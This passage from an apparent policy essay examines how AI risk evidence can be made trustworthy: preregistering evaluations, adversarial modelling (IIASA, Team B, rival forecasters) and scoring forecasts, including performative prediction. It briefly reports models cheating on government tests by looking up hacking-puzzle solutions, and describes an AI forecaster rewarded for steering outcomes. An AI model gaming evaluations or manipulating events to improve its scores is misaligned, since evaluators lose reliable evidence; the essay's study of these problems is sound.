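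Companies can also revise the promise, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their safety frameworks. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that people should act on the commitments they would have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI seemed to deceive its users, and that models have now met or nearly met such conditions. The worry that people get used to each new capability is reasonable, but the author chose these conditions knowing which ones models had met, and no dated document shows what anyone would have signed in 2020.

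### What a plan cannot fix

A tester who registers a method in advance still chooses the question. Zhang and colleagues found that AI gave people a fourfold gain in accuracy overall, but on one of the eight sets of problems, about virology, people with AI scored 0.53 and people without it scored 0.58. They suspect this was because everyone had been given the key scientific paper. A tester could have registered that set alone, followed the plan perfectly and reported no benefit from AI. Outside reviewers could object to such a plan before the test, as they do with a registered report, but few developers give them that power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company at 25% for outside vetting of its test methods, partly because the company sought outside views only "as deemed appropriate".

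A tester can also run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a study now and running it on the next suitable model released, which nobody can have tried yet. They tested this on two questions where they knew there was no real effect. Set-ups that produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for one question and 32 of 44 for the other. In a test they had registered themselves, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared.

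Some of this protection comes from running the test again. On the question with 44 cases, a false finding meant that a model gave the desired answer at least 53 times in 100 when the true figure was 50. A model that guessed at random would do this about 31% of the time, so a second run would fail to repeat the finding about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. The method also works less well against a developer, which has early versions of its next model months before anyone else.

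Models can also change after a study is registered. Participants in the laboratory trial were given GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out partway through, so the trial's result describes a mixture of models. A company may also update a model without changing its name. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that a registered test failed on reliability when it used models through shared online services. A plan can deal with foreseeable changes by specifying the exact model version and a rule for choosing a replacement.

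Other cases need a dated amendment. When NIST's testing body, CAISI, searched its old test records, it found that models had cheated, for example by looking up solutions to hacking puzzles online. A scoring rule that counts those answers as successes should be changed. The tester should publish the old rule, the new rule, the date of the change and the reason for it. Where possible, it should also publish the score under both rules, so that readers can see how much the change affected the result.

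Secrecy is harder to reconcile with registration. Published biology tasks might help an attacker, and published questions can end up in a model's training data. Testers can instead deposit a sealed plan with a third party that records the date. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text, and release the file later. CAISI could have done this when it committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4. But a tester could seal twenty plans and later open only the one that suited the result. The third party therefore has to publish how many plans each tester has deposited, and someone with clearance has to be able to read those that stay secret. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests what a developer might disclose at that stage, including who will run the evaluations,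 with what resources and for how long.

A promise to publish a test's result, whatever it is, needs a deadline and someone other than the tester to enforce it. If the public register lists every planned test with its due date, people can at least see when a result is missing, even if the details are too dangerous to publish. A regulator could then treat an overdue result as inconclusive, which under the invented plan would leave the stronger safeguards in place.

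## Does setting rival modellers against each other help?

A tester who registers a plan still chooses the question and the assumptions, and may not notice which of them a critic would attack. Adversarial modelling involves critics directly by having people with opposed views or interests build, attack or jointly test a model. An outsider can re-run someone else's model, several teams can answer the same question separately, or opponents can design a test together. An organisation can also employ its own critics and let them block a model they think is unsound.

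### Re-running an energy model

In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, published *Energy in a Finite World* after seven years' work. The book used a set of computer models to project the world's energy supply over the next half-century, and its urgent policy recommendations received wide publicity. In 1983 the institute also published Bill Keepin's working paper *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, which attacked the projections.

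In the journal version, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), Keepin first treated the models as a black box and compared their inputs with their outputs. Several of the main results were already in the input data and passed through the models unchanged. He then varied the inputs and found that small changes could greatly alter the results, which the institute had called robust.

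An invented example shows how one model can have both faults. Suppose it meets demand for 100 units of energy as cheaply as possible. The modellers cap oil at 40 units and coal at 35, and both are cheaper than anything else, so the model uses all it can of each. It gets the other 25 units from nuclear power, which costs 10 per unit, because solar power costs 10.5. The results for oil and coal are just the caps the modellers set. The nuclear result depends on a 5% difference in cost, so if nuclear power cost 6% more, the model would use none of it.

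Wynne (1984), in *The institutional context of science, models, and policy*, looked at what the institute's energy team had written about its models. He found that inconsistent statements had confused outsiders, including other modellers, about how much of the policy conclusions' authority came from the formal models.

Defenders of the study replied that Keepin had criticised only its quantitative part. They saw the dispute as part of an old argument between "hard" and "soft" energy paths, roughly large power stations against renewables and efficiency. They may have been right about the motives, but anyone with the input files could check Keepin's finding, whatever their own view of nuclear power. Public code similarly made titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timelines model possible. Re-running a model can show that a conclusion depends on an assumption, but not that the assumption is wrong.

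### Auditing the question

Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see how its outputs change. Andrea Saltelli, who worked on such methods at the European Commission's research centre, and his colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. An auditor also asks who benefits from the way the modellers framed the question, which assumptions they left unstated, and whether they made the uncertainty look larger or smaller than it is. *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making* uses the IIASA study to illustrate how modelling can make some policies look more certain than they are and so close off alternatives.

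The US government's comparison of DeepSeek V4 with American models shows the difference between a sensitivity analysis and a sensitivity audit. Reweighting the tests is a sensitivity analysis, and it can turn V4's deficit against Claude Opus 4.6 into a narrow lead. In a sensitivity audit, reviewers would also ask why the government grouped models by country. A company worried about hijacked agents might learn more from a comparison of open models with closed ones, but a national ranking is useful to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry.

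Auditors have political views too, and people will argue about who benefits from a framing, whereas they can't argue about whether a number changed when they re-ran the model. An audit is therefore more useful for suggesting a missing comparison than for discrediting an existing one.

### Many teams, one dataset

In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for lighter-skinned players.

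In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues published a larger exercise, in which 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams found large negative effects and others large positive ones. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but those decisions left more than 95% of the variation in the results unexplained.

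None of these teams had a commercial or political stake in the result. An ordinary margin of error accounts for sampling error but not for the analyst's choices, so a single team's report can look much more certain than it should. A sponsor who saw all 29 red-card results before publishing one could have chosen from a wide range of estimates.

Averaging the teams' results reduces the errors particular to each team but not those the teams share. Suppose each estimate is typically off by 3 points because of the common data and by 4 points because of the team's own choices. If these errors are independent, one team's typical error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The average of ten teams is typically off by √(3² + 4²/10), or about 3.3 points, and adding more teams cannot bring this below 3. Britain's Omicron scenarios, which came from two universities, had this weakness because the modellers used Delta's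 generation time and left out voluntary caution.

Developers could have several teams reanalyse one uplift trial for far less than the cost of running another. Reanalysis can change the results, as when rereading the notebooks from the 2025 laboratory trial roughly doubled one of its success rates.

### Opponents look for a test

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a nearly permanent collapse, for example to fewer than a million people. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. The organisers found them through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded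 the project.

Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Little of even that small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

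The institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by observing that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived. The groups were much closer on the probability of a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

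Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The crux expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI had dangerous abilities to act on its own. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

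Good cruxes are rare for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If two opponents agree on how likely each result is, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to stay the same on average, unless some result would reverse which of them gives the higher probability. A test can bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely its results are.

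Suppose a concerned forecaster, whose forecast is now 25%, thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing a test of autonomy by 2030. She would move to 28% if it passed and 13% if it failed. A sceptic, whose forecast is now 1%, thinks AI has a 20% chance of passing, and would move to 3% if it passed and 0.5% if it failed. The gap between their forecasts is 24 points today. It would shrink to 12.5 points if AI failed but grow to 25 if AI passed, because she would raise her forecast slightly more than he would. An onlooker who thought the two results equally likely would expect a gap of about 19 points. This test is invented, and the real participants found nothing as useful.

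Rival modellers may still agree on what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is correct for any policy that costs less than 1% of the loss it would prevent.

The study was small, and its two groups differed in profession and social circle as well as in opinion. But adversarial collaborations in other fields also seem to change few minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports survey responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than usual and the results better. They rarely gave up their theories, and one said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it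 is.

A joint test can still improve the question. In *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) had opponents register two studies of whether political views affect how people respond to evidence. The studies had 6,181 participants, and Bowes and colleagues concluded that the answer depended on how the question was asked. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have since used AI to assist this kind of collaboration in a dispute among psychologists.

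However, opponents may settle on a test because they can all make a prediction about it, even if it matters little to any of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that searching for such a test can lead to one that is peripheral to the dispute. Forecasters who disagree about the risk of extinction by 2100 face the same temptation, because a benchmark score in 2030 is easy to define but may reveal little about that risk.

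### A critic inside the organisation

In 2011 American bank regulators asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", and they kept the term when they replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change" to a model.

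A critic who lacks even one of these is of little use. An expert who reports to the person who built the model may keep quiet, and managers can ignore an independent expert who has no authority. Keepin's role was different, because he could publish his objections but could not stop anyone from using the projections.

The new guidance gives this critic less support. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, it contains less than the 2011 version about validators' independence, reporting lines and pay, and about their explicit authority to challenge developers. It emphasises the rigour of a review over the reviewers' position in the organisation. That is sensible if reviewers are free to be rigorous, but this freedom usually depends on their pay and reporting lines.

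Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from another of the regulators, says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

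An AI developer could adopt the three requirements anyway. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal tests can stop a release, but not whether the testers could have stopped it if the company's leaders had objected. A developer could answer that question by publishing who can block a release, who can overrule them, and how often each has done so.

### Team B

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies regularly produced joint estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed these estimates understated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman proposed that outsiders produce a competing analysis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

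Three outside panels received the data that the agencies had used. Two studied technical questions. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. In its report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), the team wrote that its members had been "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Its task was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies thought. Nobody set up a panel to test the case that they were less ambitious.

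This made the verdict almost worthless as evidence. If a panel would find a good case for unusual Soviet ambition whether or not that ambition existed, readers have no reason to change their estimate when it finds one. They can still learn from its arguments. Team B mainly argued that the agencies relied too heavily on satellites and other technical sources, and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The team concluded that those leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

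Some of Team B's reasoning was poor. The agencies doubted that the Soviet Union would soon be able to find American missile submarines in the open ocean. Team B noted that Soviet researchers had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines other than by sound. It found it hard to understand why no such system had appeared, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. But finding no system should have made one seem less likely. For example, if there was an even chance that a system existed, and American intelligence would have missed it half the time, then finding none should have lowered the chance to one in three.

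Team B also forecast that Soviet factories would have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Soviet Union had 235 in 1984. The forecast was therefore about twice the actual number, though close to the total ever built, which The Space Review puts at almost 500. The Los Angeles Times also reported that Congress's auditors had found that the United States overestimated Soviet air defences.

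The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the episode in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It considered outside review legitimate and said that the two technical panels had worked well, with give and take on both sides. But it found that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. That panel was supposed to produce alternatives to the current estimate but spent much of its effort attacking old ones. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known, articulate opponents.

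Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why past estimates had gone wrong should naturally consist of people who had disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking who was right about the Soviet Union.

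Moynihan's argument is a good reason to recruit critics, but not from only one side. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a comment in the CIA's files, fairly assesses the content of the B Team's report. It calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepts that the agencies had done too little to understand Soviet thinking.

Details of Team B's report had by then leaked to the press in what the committee called a garbled and one-sided form, though it could not find out who was responsible. Podvig (2008) recounts in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that an influential group of experts and politicians, many of them associated with the Committee on the Present Danger, argued that Moscow was seeking the ability to win by striking first. The same view was prominent in Team B's report. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *It's Time to Bench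 'Team B'*, the Committee on the Present Danger and other conservative groups welcomed the report enthusiastically.

People who already wanted a harder line used the report to support their position, which Boswell calls substantiating use. Moynihan observed in 1978 that the team's view of Soviet intentions had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year. That does not prove the report caused the American military build-up of the 1980s, since Soviet forces were growing. The report still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of it and argued that some of the faults it identified persist in American intelligence.

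### When rivalry corrects errors

Team B had the agencies' data in 1976, but its members were chosen from one side of the dispute, so sharing data is not enough without balanced selection. The Senate committee wanted future panels to be broadly representative. For AI, a government could let each side of a dispute name half of a panel and give both halves the same time and staff. Choosing only people who fear AI, or only people who invest in it, would repeat Team B's mistake.

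Rival modellers can't correct each other's handling of data that only one of them has seen. For example, outsiders who dispute how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research have not seen the evidence that the company redacted but METR saw. Where publishing such material would be dangerous or help competitors, someone who disagrees with the first reviewer could read it in confidence.

Rival modellers also have to answer the same question. DeepSeek and the US government's testers disagreed about how far V4 lagged largely because they used different tests, and each could have run the other's. A sponsor should word the question so that either answer is possible, which Team B's sponsors did not do. The Senate committee advised that policymakers "must define the questions, not the answers".

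Finally, readers need to see where the rivals still disagree. Wallop complained that the agencies had long confined dissent to little footnotes, and a consensus range can hide it just as well. If each side publishes its own estimate and assumptions, neither has to leak its estimate, and officials can see whether the disagreement affects their decision.

The AI risk collaboration met most of these conditions, but the two sides remained almost as far apart as before. Rivalry can expose a hidden assumption or a bad calculation, but it has much less effect on people who start from different views of how the world changes. A regulator may not need the two sides to agree. If a developer's analysts and its critics' analysts both put a model's uplift below the threshold, the regulator can allow its release with some confidence. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the regulator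 can treat the result as inconclusive and keep the stronger safeguards.

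## Does scoring past forecasts help?

When rival forecasters can't persuade each other, readers can wait to see whose forecasts come true. This test is fair only if the forecasters have written down probabilities and the scoring rule doesn't reward them for misstating their beliefs.

### The Brier score

The best-known rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score is

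(p − outcome)²,

where p is the announced probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p. Their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

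The announced probability p affects only the last term, which is smallest when p = q, so honesty gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 if they announce 0.7, 0.25 if they announce 0.9 and 0.30 if they announce 1. A rule that used the absolute difference between p and the outcome would reward exaggeration, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for announcing 0.7 and 0.30 for announcing 1.

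Statisticians call a rule that rewards honesty in this way a proper scoring rule. The proof assumes that q stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the gap may reflect who took part.

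Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also included short-range questions, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
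| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' has a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25.

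Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists did worse on green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They were right about AI and wrong about carbon capture.

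Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. An official who receives an expert forecast should therefore ask how it compares with a straight extrapolation.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts about AI from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who took the leaders' predictions for the next six months and expected them to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

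| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
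| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd had a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he had argued that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. But he published his own misses, and earlier contests showed a similar pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers'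 forecasts had improved, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The verdict also depends on which forecasts the reviewer picks and how they grade them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. The same survey was 20 points too low on a hacking benchmark. The website AI Forecast Ledger grades what it considers the loudest predictions. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one hit among five settled predictions, and the misses included claims by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI about 2025. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. The company leaders' claims also came without probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score.

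### What a track record says about motive

An official who trusted superforecasters over company leaders, because the leaders sell AI, would have expected slower progress than occurred. Todd also ranks the scenario *AI 2027*, written by people who want to slow AI down, among the most accurate forecasts. Interested parties on both sides did better than people with no stake. A forecaster's motive is a reason to check the forecast, but it can't replace a track record as evidence of accuracy.

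Company leaders may have been more accurate because they see unreleased models and know what their staff are working on. They can also help make their forecasts come true, for example by assigning more people to a benchmark. The questions also provide fewer independent tests than they seem to, because nearly all of them were affected by the same unexpected speedup in model improvement. Anyone who is always optimistic about AI progress would therefore have scored well.

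People who accurately forecast what AI can do may not be as accurate about how it will affect the world. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. None of the questions in his review tested whether anyone can predict a catastrophe.

### Scoring rivals in the open

American public health has gone much further than AI policy in scoring rival forecasters. In April 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, teams submitted forecasts of deaths, and later of cases and hospital admissions, to a public archive. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the archive held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. The Hub combined each week's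 forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble, which the CDC published.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 of these models on how well they predicted deaths up to four weeks ahead. The scoring rule penalised a forecast range for being wide and for missing the actual number. The baseline was a formula that set next week's deaths equal to last week's. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, but nine of the other models did no better than the baseline, and the worst had more than three times its error. Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead.

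Poor scores also led the CDC to stop posting COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021. A forecaster's 95% range should contain the true figure 95% of the time. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, report that when cases surged in November 2020, the ensemble's ranges for the following week contained the true figure less than half the time. Similar failures followed in later surges. An agency that wanted forecasts only to lend it authority would have had little reason to withdraw them.

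Imperial's Report 9 projected deaths under policies that might never be adopted. The Hub instead asked for unconditional forecasts that allowed for whatever governments and the public might do, so there was always an outcome to score them against. But most teams still built assumptions about policy and behaviour into their forecasts.

AI forecasters could copy the Hub's shared questions, open archive and simple baseline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. But the Hub could check forecasts for 50 states every week, and forecasts of serious harm from AI have no comparable set of outcomes to be checked against.

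### When the forecast changes the outcome

The proof that scoring rewards honest forecasts fails if announcing a forecast changes the probability of the event. Suppose a technology is more likely to succeed when investors expect it to, so that announcing a probability p makes its chance of success 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate forecast is then 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| Announced probability | True probability after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
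|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast has the worst expected score in the table. A forecaster who announces 1 can expect a score of 0.10, even though the true chance is then 0.9, because the announcement makes the outcome easier to predict. Announcing 0 works equally well. Forecasters who care only about their scores will therefore push the technology towards either success or failure.

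The distortion can be smaller when a forecast makes the event less likely. Suppose warnings of an attack lead to precautions, so that a forecast of p makes the probability of an attack 0.42 − 0.4p. The accurate forecast is then 0.30, but a forecaster gets the best score by announcing about 0.34, which lowers the true probability to about 0.28.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. This holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, under fairly mild assumptions. In simulations with the Brier score, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

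They also describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, so a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate once published. The Brier score rates the 10% and 90% forecasts equally, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank will probably survive.

### Can the rule be repaired?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for questions with two possible answers, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the rule's designer likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the rewards would have to be extremely uneven. An expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more possible answers, no rule can guarantee this degree of accuracy.

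Limiting each forecaster's influence is more practical. Suppose investors see only the average of 100 forecasts, and 99 people say 0.5. If the last person says 1, the average rises to 0.505 and the chance of success to 0.504. That person can expect a score of about 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 expected from an honest forecast. Prediction markets with many small traders work in a similar way. This protection fails if the forecasters coordinate, or if one of them is a developer who can decide the outcome.

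*Performative Prediction* describes repeated retraining on fresh results, a method that does not reward an AI forecaster for changing what happens. In the investment example, a forecaster that started at 1 would move to 0.9, 0.82 and then 0.76, and would need 18 rounds to come within one percentage point of 0.5. The method needs many similar events, so it can't help with a single event such as the first AI-assisted pandemic.

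Some researchers propose that forecasters predict the outcome of each available policy and that the decision-maker sometimes choose a policy at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. For AI, this would occasionally require a government to release an AI model that forecasters considered dangerous. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to its model of forecasting and derives scores that discourage manipulation. This approach would require an auditor whom the forecaster could not influence.

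### Warnings, conditions and rare disasters

An honest forecaster can score badly because people heeded their warning. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an attack at 80% and another puts it at 10%. The government believes the first and takes precautions, which lower the chance to 20%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is now 0.52 and the second's is 0.17, where lower is better, although the second might have been badly wrong had nobody acted.

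The first forecaster could have said "80% if nobody acts", but that forecast couldn't have been scored once the government acted. Prediction markets refund bets in such cases.

Even when the condition in a conditional forecast is met, the forecast may not show what a policy would achieve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, governments might pause AI only after alarming incidents, so disasters could be more common after pauses even if pausing prevents some of them. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

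Scores reveal little about forecasts of rare disasters. If no disaster happens, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said one in a million scores almost exactly zero. This small difference matters because people's estimates of very low probabilities can be very unstable. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages.

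Scoring people only on whether they foresaw a disaster would be worse. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasts only at an epidemic's turning points may reward models that regularly predict extreme changes, even when none occur. A commentator who predicts an AI catastrophe every year has the same advantage if one happens and nobody counts the years when the prediction was wrong.

### From short questions to long ones

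Officials would like to use forecasters' records on short-run questions to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. The 2022 tournament has given them little help so far. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so the superforecasters' errors about AI benchmarks don't show that their extinction estimates were too low. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

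Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far away. But the same pattern could appear if the worried people sincerely expect the danger to come later. Embarrassing feedback is also just as far away for people who give very low estimates for 2100.

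The institute has tried rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, because it can score those predictions immediately. The people who predicted best gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk, but they may only have understood the other participants well. A group can also agree and be wrong, as both groups were about the Mathematical Olympiad.

Skill at forecasting in other fields also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions in which collective forecasts were generally reliable but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Alexander calls AI an anomaly for forecasting. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

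### How could an evaluator be scored?

A dangerous-capability evaluation usually ends in a verdict such as "no significant uplift", which includes no probability to score. Before a model's release, evaluators could also forecast, for example, the probability that outsiders will get past its safeguards within a month, or that someone will use it for a specified kind of serious attack within a year. A simple baseline would assume that the new model will have the same record as the last one.

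Misuse is the outcome the public cares about, but forecasts of it are hard to score reliably because investigators can miss cases. Suppose two evaluators assess the same 20 models. The first gives each model a 30% chance of serious misuse, and the second gives each 5%. If investigators confirm misuse of four models, the first evaluator has the better (lower) average score, 0.170 against 0.183. If they miss one of those cases, the second has the better score, 0.138 against 0.150. Developers hold many of the records that would reveal misuse, so someone else should decide whether it occurred.

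Misuse records also leave out any model that a developer withholds because of a bad evaluation result. If an evaluator's strongest warnings always led developers to withhold the model, the evaluator would be scored only on its milder warnings. Evaluators could also forecast what a second team will find with more time and better tools. That team could test a withheld model as easily as a released one, and a large gap between the two sets of results would show how much the first evaluator had missed. OpenAI could still allow such a test of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.
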